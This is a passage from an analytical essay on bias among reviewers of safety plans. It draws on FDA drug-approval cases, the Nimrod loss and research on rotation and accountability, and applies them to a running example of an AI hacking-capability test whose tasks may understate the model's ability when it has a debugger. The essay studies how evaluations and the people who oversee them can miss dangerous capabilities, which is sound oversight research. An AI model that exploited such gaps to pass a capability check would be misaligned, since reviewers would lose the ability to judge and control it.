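Rosebraugh states that the review division itself withdrew the agreement. The division then refused to reconsider, and officials at two higher levels upheld its decision. It is unclear whether the people who withdrew the agreement had also signed it in 2009. There was some continuity above them, since by 2015 Rosebraugh had spent about ten years in senior posts at the office that oversees the division. But if the division's staff had changed, the case would be evidence that an organisation can abandon its own agreement, which is easier than a person abandoning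 their own judgment.

### How strong a counterexample is it?

The division gave up the endpoint even though it had agreed to it, reaffirmed it and let the company spend heavily relying on it. A strong version of the commitment hypothesis, in which reviewers cling to any plan they helped to settle, can't explain that decision.

A committed reviewer could also easily have set aside the evidence against the endpoint. Amarin points out that the three trials tested different drugs, mostly in different patients. About 74% of the patients in HPS2-THRIVE had normal triglyceride levels. Nobody had shown that Vascepa failed to protect the heart, so the trials were only undercutting evidence, like the debugger report in the hacking example.

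A milder bias is harder to rule out. The FDA reaffirmed the agreement two months after the first contrary trial and withdrew it only after the third. The reviewer in the earlier example, who discounted contrary findings, would also have come to doubt the plan after three of them, but later than an unbiased reviewer would.

The FDA had respectable reasons to wait. In May 2011 it asked an advisory committee what to do about Trilipix, which it had approved for use with statins and which was closely related to the drug tested in ACCORD-Lipid. Only four of the 13 members voted to withdraw that approval, and the two niacin trials were still expected to provide better evidence.

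The agency moved more slowly on drugs it had already approved. It withdrew Amarin's agreement less than eight months after researchers presented the HPS2-THRIVE results, but took just over two years to remove the approvals for using Trilipix and a niacin drug with statins. Officials may find it harder to give up an approval than an agreement about a trial. The delay may also have a more ordinary cause, such as the time needed to analyse the full results, which came out in July 2014.

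It was easier for the FDA to change its mind about Amarin because the contrary evidence was public, an outside committee had just voted, and officials could say that the science had changed since 2009. Amarin disputes that the science had changed. It argues that everyone knew in 2009 that the link between lowering triglycerides and preventing heart attacks was unproven, and that this was why the FDA insisted on REDUCE-IT. If Amarin is right, the officials reversed a judgment they had made knowing the link was unproven, and the case is a stronger counterexample than the agency's account suggests.

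The division's refusal to reconsider is weaker evidence of open-mindedness. By then it had a new decision to defend.

### What happened to Vascepa later

REDUCE-IT eventually found that patients taking Vascepa had fewer cardiovascular events. In November 2019 the same advisory committee voted 16 to 0 to recommend approving the drug for reducing cardiovascular risk (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Unanimously in Favor of Expanding Amarin’s Vascepa Label*). The FDA then approved a wider use.

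Lower triglycerides may have been an inadequate endpoint even though the drug works, so the FDA was not necessarily wrong to withdraw the agreement. The agency had to decide whether they were good enough evidence of a benefit, and a drug can protect the heart in other ways. In JELIS, an earlier Japanese trial, adding the same fish-oil ingredient to a statin reduced major coronary events by 19%, although patients' triglycerides were not especially high to begin with. Amarin itself says nobody knows whether lowering triglycerides produced that benefit.

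The withdrawal still delayed approval of a use that proved worthwhile. The harm to patients was smaller than the delay suggests, because doctors could legally prescribe Vascepa for these patients throughout, and in August 2015 a federal judge ruled in *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration* that the company could tell doctors truthfully about the unapproved use. The lawsuit did not challenge the withdrawal itself.

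### Aduhelm and the joint working group

Aduhelm is an antibody that reduces amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an independent committee found them unlikely to succeed. Biogen came to believe that further analysis could still show a benefit. The main account of what followed is *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the staffs of two US House committees. The staffs had access to more than 500,000 pages of documents, but the committees' leaders had opened the investigation because they already had doubts about the approval.

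In May 2019 Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, discussed the data with Biogen's head of research at a conference. At a formal meeting on 14 June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together in a working group. According to the minutes, the data set was "large but incomplete, complicated, and partially discordant". Only one of the two trials appeared to show a benefit.

Under the Amarin agreement, the FDA had settled ANCHOR's endpoint before the trial produced results. The working group was instead looking for the best reading of results that already existed, so the officials were helping to write the equivalent of a safety case rather than an assurance plan.

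Over the next year, the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The exact number is unknown because the FDA kept no clear record of its informal contacts. An FDA clinical reviewer told the congressional staff that Biogen kept the notes of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the agency.

FDA statisticians belonged to the group at first. In September 2019, one of them told colleagues that the data did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. Around October, after the statisticians raised their concerns, the group stopped inviting them to its meetings.

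Biogen applied for approval in July 2020, and the FDA scheduled a meeting of outside advisers for November. The agency and the company normally give advisers separate briefing documents, so advisers can compare the company's argument with the agency's assessment. This time they wrote one together. Only the FDA's cancer office had done this before, nine times, and that office told internal reviewers it would have hesitated to do so when FDA reviewers disagreed.

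The joint document made it hard to tell the FDA's arguments from Biogen's. FDA staff showed Biogen drafts of the agency's responses to the company's case, and in October 2020 they asked Biogen to take a paragraph the FDA had written and move it into Biogen's section. The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after others had started writing.

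### From rejection to approval

None of the 11 advisers recommended approval. In spring 2021 an internal FDA council that advises on difficult decisions also gave unfavourable feedback on approving Aduhelm in the ordinary way, which requires evidence that a drug helps patients.

Officials then turned to accelerated approval, which allows the FDA to rely on a surrogate if it is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. They used the reduction in amyloid plaque as the surrogate. Dunn had told the advisers in November that the agency was not using amyloid in this way, and the FDA had written in its 2018 guidance on Alzheimer's drugs that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. The agency did not present the new argument to the advisers or the council.

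The neuroscience office's recommendation went to senior officials on 26 April 2021. The heads of the FDA's drug, biologics and cancer centres supported accelerated approval. The head of the statistics office dissented, saying the evidence was insufficient for any type of approval. The FDA approved Aduhelm on 7 June, in a letter from Dunn.

The FDA had agreed in advance to accept a surrogate endpoint for Vascepa, but dropped it after trials of other drugs cast doubt on it. For Aduhelm, the agency adopted plaque reduction as a surrogate after the results were in, when the original argument for approval had failed and the drug was already known to reduce plaque. A formal agreement before the Aduhelm trials might have made that switch harder, or at least more conspicuous.

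The FDA had some new evidence for its change of position. It told the House committees that it had relied on data from three amyloid-reducing drugs, including results not available when the advisers met. Later trials of such drugs had mixed results. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that one of them, lecanemab, slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. Two months later a similar drug from Roche failed in two trials. These results do not prove that the approval was a false pass, although the advisers had good reason to find the case for ordinary approval inadequate.

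### The FDA's own review

The consumer group Public Citizen complained to the FDA about its closeness to Biogen, and the agency's medical policy office investigated. Its reviewers finished on 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval. They found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen's application were inappropriate. The collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects", but Alzheimer's patients badly needed treatments, and FDA policy encourages early work with companies in such circumstances.

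They were more critical of the joint briefing document, concluding that it was inappropriate when FDA reviewers disagreed so strongly and that it gave more weight to the favourable view. They recommended using joint documents only when the agency has a single position on the data.

The director of the medical policy office had supported accelerated approval in April, so the review was not independent of the decision. Its criticism of the document is therefore more persuasive than its reassurance about the contacts. Its defence of the contacts is still reasonable, because refusing to discuss confusing data until a company formally applied could delay a useful drug, and 115 contacts are not in themselves evidence of bias.

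### Did collaboration cause the approval?

Dunn may have believed in Aduhelm before the collaboration began. The internal reviewers cited his view that one trial was possibly "a home run" as a reason for working closely with Biogen. The House committees object that the FDA agreed to the working group before anyone had done the analysis needed to support such confidence. The criticism is fair, but it also weakens the case that co-writing caused the bias. Dunn's enthusiasm seems to have come first, and an official who is already convinced will both collaborate more and approve more readily.

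The statisticians worked in the group for several months but remained sceptical. They may have resisted commitment because their job was to test the analysis, or because they left before they had put much work into it. They may also have read the data correctly.

Two of the senior officials who backed the approval in April 2021 ran the agency's biologics and cancer centres and had no evident part in the working group, so pride in its work is unlikely to explain their votes. They may have found the amyloid argument convincing, felt pressure to offer patients something, or deferred to the neuroscience office. If they deferred, one committed official could have influenced the outcome through colleagues who were not committed themselves.

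The case shows more clearly how collaboration can weaken the checks on a reviewer who is already convinced. The working group continued without its critics, and the advisers received a document that favoured approval. Both would be harmful even if nobody had become more attached to the drug by working on it.

Two cases can't establish how often reviewers defend evidence they helped shape. Both became well known because something unusual happened, while the many agreements that led to routine decisions attracted no lawsuit or congressional investigation. Researchers could estimate the rate better by identifying every special protocol agreement whose endpoint later evidence undermined, then comparing how often directors withdrew agreements they had made with how often directors withdrew agreements they had inherited. Directors don't change jobs at random, so this would be weaker evidence than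 an experiment, but it would use real decisions by experienced reviewers.

In both cases, people who had not helped shape the evidence saw its weaknesses. The Vascepa advisers doubted the surrogate, and the Aduhelm advisers doubted the one favourable trial. The FDA could overrule both committees. It took the Vascepa advisers' advice within two weeks, but it approved Aduhelm on another basis without asking the advisers about it. That would have been harder if their verdict had carried any authority.

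## Fresh second reviewers, rotation and cooling-off periods

When a reviewer is committed to a plan they helped write, a simple remedy is to have someone else judge it, as outside advisers judged the evidence in both drug cases. Researchers who study escalation of commitment have long recommended this for failing investments, because a newcomer has no earlier mistake to justify.

A second reviewer who had no part in the plan can still fail for other reasons, as the hacking example shows.

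| What a second reviewer needs | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| No part in writing the plan | The second reviewer suggested some of the 40 tasks and defends them |
| No loyalty to the first reviewer | A close colleague doesn't want to embarrass the person who chose the tasks |
| Sight of the evidence before the first verdict | The second reviewer reads that 7 is comfortably below 12 and never thinks about debuggers |
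| A mandate to question the plan | The second reviewer confirms that the model solved 7 tasks and stops there |
| Power to report | The second reviewer raises the problem with the first reviewer, who leaves it out of the report |

### How much a second reviewer can add

Suppose the first reviewer misses a serious flaw in a plan 50% of the time and the second misses it 40% of the time. The developer must fix the plan if either objects, so the flaw remains only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time.

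In practice, the errors will probably overlap. Two specialists with the same training may both forget about debuggers, and some flaws are hard for anyone to see. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two reviewers' chances of missing a flaw, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the errors are independent. Then:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If the two reviewers' errors were independent, both would miss the flaw 20% of the time. A correlation of 0.6 between their errors adds 0.6 × √(0.25 × 0.24) ≈ 0.15, so both miss it about 35% of the time.

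| Correlation between misses | Both reviewers miss the flaw | Extra flaws the second reviewer catches per 100 flawed plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 23 |
| 0.6 | 35% | 15 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 10 |

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer misses 69% of the flaws that got past the first, despite missing only 40% of flaws overall. A reviewer's general record can therefore be a poor guide to what they will add as a second reviewer. A less skilled reviewer who misses 60% of flaws, but whose errors are independent of the first reviewer's, would reduce the joint miss rate to 30%. A competent person from a different background than the first reviewer may be a better choice than the best available person from the same background.

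These miss rates are invented, and the correlation for real safety plans is unknown. An organisation could estimate it by planting known flaws in practice plans and giving each plan to two reviewers separately.

Letting either reviewer reject a plan also leads to more wrongful rejections. If the first reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of adequate plans and the second 20%, and these errors are independent, at least one of them will reject 28% of adequate plans (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28).

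### Loyalty to the first reviewer

A newcomer who identifies with the person who made the original choice may defend that choice as if it were their own. This is called vicarious escalation. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) tested for it with a version of Staw's scenario. In the first experiment, 55 students read that another student, BG, had put $5 million into one division of a company. Over the next five years, that division did worse than the one BG had passed over. Some students had to imagine what BG thought and felt when making the decision, while the rest had to stay objective. All 55 then split another $10 million between the two divisions.

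Those who had imagined BG's point of view split the money almost evenly, giving the failing division $5.29 million on average. The others favoured the division that had done better and gave the failing one $3.87 million on average (p = 0.04 for the difference).

The second experiment was closer to a reviewer's task because the 54 students judged someone else's choice of employee. The employee had run a project late and over budget and had failed to win an important contract. Students who had first written about a day in the hiring manager's life from the manager's point of view gave the employee more pay and holiday than students who had written about it without being told to take that view. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations.

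In the third experiment, the participants knew nothing about the first decision-maker. The researchers asked 33 economics students to write about a time they had worked either with other people or alone, then gave them the investment problem. Those who had written about working with others gave the failing division $5.45 million, compared with $3.33 million from the rest. They also felt worse about themselves after seeing the results of someone else's decision, and this seemed to explain part of the difference.

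Gunia and colleagues reported four experiments in the published version, but the three earlier samples are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Because those three experiments had no group that made the first choice themselves, they also can't show whether a sympathetic newcomer is as biased as the original decision-maker or only somewhat more biased than a detached newcomer.

These results bear on how a first reviewer should hand over the work. If the first reviewer explained the choice of each task in a long meeting, the second reviewer would learn useful things but would also be taking the first reviewer's point of view. A written list of the tasks and the reasons for them might convey the same information while creating less sympathy for the first reviewer, although nobody seems to have tested this.

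### Seeing the evidence before the verdict

The auditing experiments give some reason for initially withholding the first reviewer's tests and verdict from the second reviewer, although the evidence that a favourable verdict misleads the second reviewer is weak.

Before seeing the 40 tasks, a second reviewer could list what a good test of hacking ability should include. They would then read the plan, the results and the debugger report, and record a view before opening the first reviewer's verdict. Writing the list first should make the two reviewers less likely to miss the same problems.

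Using a fresh second reviewer takes more time, especially if they have to reconstruct missing material, as the DeepMind reviewers did. The second reviewer should therefore get the system description and raw results immediately, and wait only for the first reviewer's opinions.

### Asking whether the plan is adequate

In *The Efficacy of Third-Party Consultation in Preventing Managerial Escalation of Commitment*, Kadous and Sedor (2004) tested in two experiments whether outside consultants can stop managers from persisting with failing projects. According to Loh, Coyte and Cheng, in *Is a fresh pair of eyes always better?*, the consultants recommended stopping only if their task was to decide whether the project should continue. Consultants with that task were also more likely to recognise the project's problems. A reviewer asked only to check the model's score could likewise read the debugger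 report without seeing why it matters.

But asking for concerns can backfire when the reviewer is a colleague. Loh and colleagues had 160 postgraduate accounting students play either in-house or outside consultants reviewing a project to develop a graphics chip. The launch was late, production was below forecast, and another investment was expected to return more, yet the project manager had decided to continue. In each group, some students only had to check that the manager had followed procedure, while others also had to tell top management about any concerns.

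All the students then said how far they agreed with the manager, and whether they would arrange a meeting with top management to discuss the decision.

| Role and task | Agreement with the manager (1 to 10) | Willingness to meet top management (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, check procedure only | 3.33 | 6.39 |
| Employee, also report concerns | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| Outsider, check procedure only | 3.56 | 6.08 |
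| Outsider, also report concerns | 3.84 | 6.03 |

Employees who had to report concerns agreed more with the manager and were less willing to go to top management. Having to report made little difference to outsiders. Loh and colleagues suggest that the requirement made employees feel they were choosing between their colleagues and their bosses. In line with this, employees rated loyalty to the project team as a stronger influence than outsiders did (4.72 against 3.82).

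These averages come from 104 of the 160 students, because the researchers excluded people who misunderstood their task or role. Of the 45 who misunderstood the task, 34 were assigned only to check procedure, so the students who remained in that group may have been unusually careful readers. With everyone included, the evidence that the request affected employees and outsiders differently was weaker (p = 0.069 for willingness to meet management and 0.125 for agreement). Even the most reluctant group was inclined to speak up, averaging 5 out of 7.

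The two sets of experiments are compatible because Loh and colleagues made the project's problems obvious, so their consultants did not need a prompt to notice them. A gap in an assurance plan is usually harder to see, and a reviewer who is not asked about adequacy may miss it. The safest arrangement is to choose an outsider and ask them directly whether the plan is adequate.

Insiders can be stricter than outsiders. Loh and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Stefaniak and others in which internal auditors identified more strongly with the company than external auditors did, but judged its controls less leniently, perhaps because they cared more about its long-term health. Loyalty to an organisation could therefore make a reviewer tougher, even if loyalty to the colleague who wrote the plan makes them more lenient.

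The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Credit Risk Review Systems* allows smaller banks to use loan officers as reviewers if the officers are independent of the loans they assess. This keeps officers from reviewing their own loans, but it doesn't stop them from going easy on a colleague who is a friend.

### Power to report

A second reviewer's objections help only if someone acts on them. If the two reviewers' errors are independent but the decision-maker ignores half of the second reviewer's objections, a second reviewer who finds 60% of flaws prompts changes for only 30%. A flaw then survives 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the time, as it did when the reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.6.

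The second reviewer should at least report directly to whoever makes the final decision, not through the first reviewer or the developer. A right to publish objections would make them harder to ignore, and a veto would make them binding. The Aduhelm advisers had a public vote but no veto. A veto would also make the second reviewer's mistaken objections binding, so it makes most sense where a false pass would be much worse than a delay.

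### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan with all 14 people on board had a safety case with an independent adviser. The executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the adviser failed.

BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, drew up the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, advised on the work. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The hazards left both open and unclassified included the fire risk from a hot-air duct close to the fuel system, and that duct later ignited the fire. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

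QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports, but it signed off the work without reading any of them. It also sent someone who had been inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and it never clarified its role. The ministry's team then classified the fire risk as tolerable.

Others had written the safety case, so QinetiQ's failure is less likely to have come from pride of authorship than from the assumption, widespread among those involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's conclusion that this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. When reviewers all share an assumption, their errors overlap, however many reviewers there are.

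QinetiQ was also less independent than its title of independent adviser suggested, because the ministry still owned most of the company. The ministry had sold only 37.5% of it by the time of the handover meetings, according to the National Audit Office's *The Privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007). The review's summary does not name this ownership as a cause.

A second reviewer who doesn't read the evidence misses every flaw that only the evidence would reveal. In the formula, p₂ becomes 1 and the chance that both reviewers miss the flaw returns to 50%, the same as with no second reviewer. The chance may be even higher if the first reviewer takes less care because they expect someone else to check.

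Haddon-Cave, who led the review, has since written in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that audits of safety cases tend to examine the process and neglect the substance. He quotes a former railway inspector, who told an earlier rail-crash inquiry that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

His remedy was to bring the writing of safety cases in-house and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped with the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. A report to the rail inquiry similarly argued that employees who help produce a safety case feel ownership of it and become more committed to its arguments. That commitment is useful in people who have to operate a system safely, but dangerous in a reviewer who has to judge whether the arguments are sound.

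Haddon-Cave also wanted an independent airworthiness authority, and Britain set one up in 2010. But he recommended that "the Regulator/Services" should draw up the new cases. If the regulator drafts them, it will have to judge its own work.

### When replacing the decision-maker makes things worse

Replacing a decision-maker can have drawbacks even if the newcomer is independent and well informed. According to Loh and colleagues, Boulding and others found in 2017 that keeping the same decision-maker was better for investments managed with real-options analysis, which treats the first stage of an investment as buying the right to decide later whether to continue. One plausible reason is that people who expect from the start to reconsider a decision can change course without admitting a mistake.

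An assurance plan could use the same idea. The hacking plan might require the reviewer to reopen it if anyone shows that a common tool greatly improves the model's performance. The original reviewer, who would know more than a newcomer, could then respond to the debugger report by following the plan. This would help only with problems that the plan's writers had foreseen, at least in general terms.

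Splitting decisions between people can also make the first person less careful. Loh and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Brüggen and Luft in which costs were understated more at the start when different people decided on the initial investment and its later funding. A plan writer who knows someone else will give the final verdict might similarly leave a difficult problem for that person to find.

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, studied real commercial lending decisions and found that closer monitoring and changes of decision-maker both reduced escalation. But some decision-makers resisted downgrading risky borrowers. If admitting that a loan is in trouble leads to closer monitoring or replacement, an officer who wants to avoid either has a reason not to admit it.

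The same could happen if a reviewer loses control of a plan as soon as they express doubts about it. An organisation can avoid punishing candour in this way by scheduling second reviews in advance or choosing at random which plans get one.

### Rotation and the threat of a successor

Rotation replaces people on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied its effects at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each loan officer recommended how much to lend to a set of companies and rated each company's risk every month. A bad rating could therefore reflect badly on the officer's own earlier work. The bank recommended moving a company to a new officer after three years, so officers could tell when a successor was likely to take over.

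The researchers compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same companies. During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic and less useful for predicting defaults. At the end of the second year, companies rated 2 on the five-point risk scale were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, once the researchers had accounted for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a successor was probably about to arrive, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than companies rated 1.

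The bank also rated the companies by computer from their accounts and repayment records. Those ratings showed no similar change in the third year, so the companies had not suddenly become riskier or easier to judge. Officers who ended up keeping a company beyond the third year showed the same change as those who lost it, so expecting a successor was enough to cause the change.

Officers had good reason to report bad news before a successor could. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer companies, but the damage to their career was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the problem. New officers suffered no such damage for reporting bad news in their first six months. They also did not seem to invent problems to make a good impression, since their ratings predicted defaults as well as their predecessors' final ratings did.

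This is strong evidence that rotation can make people report what they know, but weaker evidence that it cures sincere bias. The officers' ratings quickly became more accurate when a successor was due, which suggests that they had been holding back bad news, although some may have looked harder at their loans before handing them over. A reviewer who honestly believes that the 40 hacking tasks are adequate has no bad news to disclose before a successor arrives.

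The results suggest that second reviewers could be useful without being assigned to every plan. If the expectation of scrutiny is enough to improve reporting, an organisation could announce that a fresh reviewer will examine one plan in three, chosen at random after the first verdict. Every first reviewer would then have a reason to disclose known problems. For this to work, being caught hiding a problem must be worse for the reviewer than admitting it. That may not be true of an outside researcher whose career does not depend on the organisation, or of an assessor embedded in an AI company.

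### When a successor cannot check the work

Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, found that rotation made lending worse at a state-owned bank in India. The bank lent to farmers for exactly 12 months, with no payments due until the end. The farmers had no accounts or tax records, so officers had to rely mainly on their own judgment of things like a farmer's honesty. Officers moved to another branch after about three years, so the loans they made in their last year at a branch came due under someone else.

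Loans that officers made in their last six months were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that departing officers took less care because the bank could not tell whether a later default was their fault or their successor's. Loans also did worse when the officer was due to leave but stayed, so a difficult handover cannot be the whole explanation.

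Rotation still improved loan officers' behaviour where a successor could check the facts. Officers became less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before as their time at a branch neared its end, because the bank had a record of those defaults.

A successor can easily check that the model solved 7 of the 40 tasks, but may find it much harder to check whether the first reviewer thought carefully about how well those tasks represent real attacks. A reviewer who expects to leave before anyone learns whether the plan was adequate may therefore put less effort into that question. It would help if reviewers wrote down their reasons, particularly which alternatives they considered and what evidence would have changed their minds.

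### Partner rotation and cooling-off periods in auditing

Rotation in auditing limits how long the same people judge a company's accounts. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it to step aside after five consecutive years. Hertzberg and colleagues note that France, Germany and Italy also require partner rotation.

The new audit partner usually belongs to the same firm as the old one, just as the new loan officers in Argentina worked for the same bank as their predecessors. But an officer who exposed a bad loan showed skill and risked little, whereas an audit partner who exposes a predecessor's mistake may help investors sue their own firm. The threat of being exposed by a successor is therefore likely to be weaker in auditing, so the success of rotation at the bank is not a reliable guide to how well it works for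 auditors.

A cooling-off period stops someone from moving straight from doing the work to reviewing it. Before an American audit firm issues its opinion on a listed company, a quality reviewer outside the audit team examines the team's most important judgments. Generally, nobody who led either of the two previous audits can be the reviewer. A partner who led the 2026 audit could not review the 2027 or 2028 audits, but could review the 2029 audit.

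Two years may be long enough in auditing because each year's accounts contain many new figures and judgments. An assurance plan can stay the same for much longer. If the developer still uses the 40 hacking tasks after two years, the reviewer who chose them would return to judge their own work. A cooling-off period for plan reviewers should therefore last at least as long as their contributions remain in the plan.

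Long exclusions are difficult in a small field. Suppose only 12 people are qualified to review hacking tests, and a developer produces three plans a year, each with two different reviewers as co-writers. If co-writing one plan barred a reviewer from judging any of that developer's plans for two years, all 12 could be ineligible by the end of the second year. Barring them only from plans that contain their own work would leave 10 people available for each new plan, although some would be close colleagues of the two who co-wrote it.

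## Procedures that change how the original reviewer works

In a small field, the reviewer who helped write a plan may be the only person able to judge it. An organisation can still change how that reviewer works, for example by requiring them to say in advance what would count as failure or to argue against their own verdict. These procedures need few resources compared with a second reviewer, but the evidence for several of them is weak, and some don't help if the plan was inadequate from the start.

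### Failure criteria written before the results

A failure criterion is set before anyone has seen the results, and it specifies which results will count as failure. In the hacking example, the criterion is the pass mark, under which the model fails if it solves 12 or more of the 40 tasks.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to stop people from putting more money into losing projects. Commitment fell when missing a minimum target meant a change of policy, when a bad outcome was made less threatening to the person responsible, and when people were judged on how they made the decision. Judging them on the outcome tended to increase commitment.

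Targets work by removing the reviewer's discretion. Without a written pass mark, a reviewer can decide that a score of 13 is close enough. The table shows how often two models would pass the hacking test if the reviewer kept to the pass mark, and how often if the reviewer also accepted scores of 12 and 13.

| Model | Passes under the written mark | Passes under a lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Solves 35% of such tasks on average, with or without a debugger | 21% | 44% |
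| Solves 17.5% without a debugger and 60% with one | 96% | 99% |

The written mark halves the chance that the borderline model passes. It makes almost no difference for the model that becomes dangerous with a debugger, because that model scores far enough below the mark on these tasks to pass without a lenient reading. A failure criterion applies to the system being tested, so it can't reveal that the tasks were the wrong ones.

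A written criterion may even make a bad plan harder to reject. The reviewer can say that everyone agreed to a threshold of 12 and the model solved 7. Changing the test now would look like changing the standard after seeing the result, which the criterion was meant to prevent. Giving written reasons for the number may commit the reviewer to it further, as it may have done for Staw's students. Nobody seems to have tested whether written criteria have this effect on reviewers.

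The clause suggested earlier, which reopens the plan if a common tool greatly improves the model's performance, is a partial answer. It would work better with a numerical threshold, such as the tool doubling the share of tasks the model solves. But the clause only helps if someone tries other tools.

### Having to justify the process

Under process accountability, people know they will have to explain how they reached a judgment. This is meant to make them look at the evidence more critically, because they expect questions about what they read and which alternatives they considered. Simonson and Staw thought process accountability made people more vigilant, but they did not measure vigilance.

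In *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, Moser, Wolff and Soucek measured how people searched for information. Students played a manager at a chemical company mentoring a trainee. Over eight stages, they received an inbox of five or six items, most of them bad news about the trainee, and could open as many as they liked before deciding whether to keep, dismiss or transfer him.

One group of students in the experiment read that a committee had selected the trainee. Two other groups read that they had chosen him themselves, and one of these expected to explain their decision process to a panel of experts. The analysis covers 76 students.

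At any given stage, the odds of keeping the trainee were less than half as high for students who had inherited him as for students who had supposedly chosen him and faced no panel. The odds for those who expected to face the panel fell in between. The differences appeared mainly in the later stages.

Accountability affected the search for information sooner. It cut by about three quarters the odds that a student would favour good news rather than search evenly, and most of this effect came in the early stages. Moser and colleagues suggest that accountable people at first have a sensible reason to wait, because they will need good information to defend their decision. But each decision to keep the trainee adds to their commitment, and good news becomes more attractive over time.

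This account is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. The main tests of whether accountability made people give up sooner grouped or ranked the accountable students with those who had inherited the trainee. Part of the effect may therefore come from students who had made no choice to defend. The late stages also include only people who had not yet given up. If the most committed students stayed longest, searches would look more biased later even if no individual had changed.

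FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication of Simonson and Staw's 1992 study and records it as failed. In that replication, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of accountability. A second experiment, with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, also found no effect. They did not retest minimum targets, so their results don't bear on that part of the study.

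Accountability has also failed to reduce loss aversion, which may be one cause of escalation. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) reports two experiments in which neither process nor outcome accountability made any difference to loss aversion.

If an organisation uses process accountability anyway, it should announce the requirement before the reviewer comments on the first draft. People who learn that they must explain themselves only after taking a position tend to collect reasons for it. In their 1999 review of accountability research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock called this defensive bolstering. A hacking reviewer who first hears about the panel when the debugger report arrives will probably prepare a defence of the 40 tasks.

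The wording of the panel's questions also matters. A reviewer asked "Why did you choose 12?" may simply defend the number, while answering "What would have made you choose different tasks?" requires having thought of other tasks. If the effect on searching fades, a promise made at the start of a two-year project may do little by the end, and the organisation would need to hold the panel at intervals.

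### Arguing against one's own verdict

A more direct approach is to make reviewers argue the opposite of what they believe. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's present beliefs. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did, both when they judged new evidence about social issues and when they tested their impressions of someone's personality.

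The instruction for evidence on social issues was to ask whether one would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. A plan reviewer could ask nearly the same question. If the debugger report had found that debuggers made no difference to the model, would the reviewer still have complained about its small sample and unusual software? If not, those complaints are more about the conclusion than the method.

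Auditors have tried a version called counter-explanation, in which they write down why their own judgment might be wrong. Earlier experiments found that auditors who wrote an explanation of how an odd figure could have an innocent cause became more convinced that it did, while those who wrote a counter-explanation became less convinced. Asking a reviewer to draft the passage defending a plan therefore risks making the reviewer more convinced that the plan is sound.

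Chung (1997), in *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment*, studied what happens when the first judgment is right. Working alone or in groups of three, 271 accountants preparing for a professional examination, with an average age of 24, examined the stock of a fictional fast-food chain. The chain's managers had fraudulently overstated the stock. The accountants judged whether it was fairly stated, wrote down reasons their answer might be correct or reasons it might be incorrect, and then judged again.

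At first, only 19 of 77 individuals (25%) spotted the misstatement, compared with 37 of 65 groups (57%). Arguing against a wrong answer made the next answer more accurate, but arguing against a right answer made it less accurate. The evidence was inconclusive on whether working in a group strengthened the benefit or limited the damage.

Whether counter-explanation helps overall therefore depends on how often people are initially wrong. Most individuals in Chung's study were, so they had more to gain than to lose. An experienced reviewer who is usually right could lose more than they gain from having to argue against every verdict.

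An organisation can limit the damage by requiring the exercise only when the reviewer intends to pass the plan. In the earlier example, reviewers wrote 100 plans and now pass 80 of them, 8 wrongly. If arguing the opposite makes them reverse half of the false passes and a tenth of the correct ones, it prevents 4 false passes and adds about 7 wrongful rejections. This is worthwhile if a false pass does at least twice as much harm as a wrongful rejection. Both reversal rates are guesses, since Chung's experiment was about a different kind of judgment.

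In another of Chung's experiments, auditors wrote arguments both for and against a judgment, and the arguments they wrote first had more influence. So a reviewer who has to write both should probably start with the case against the plan.

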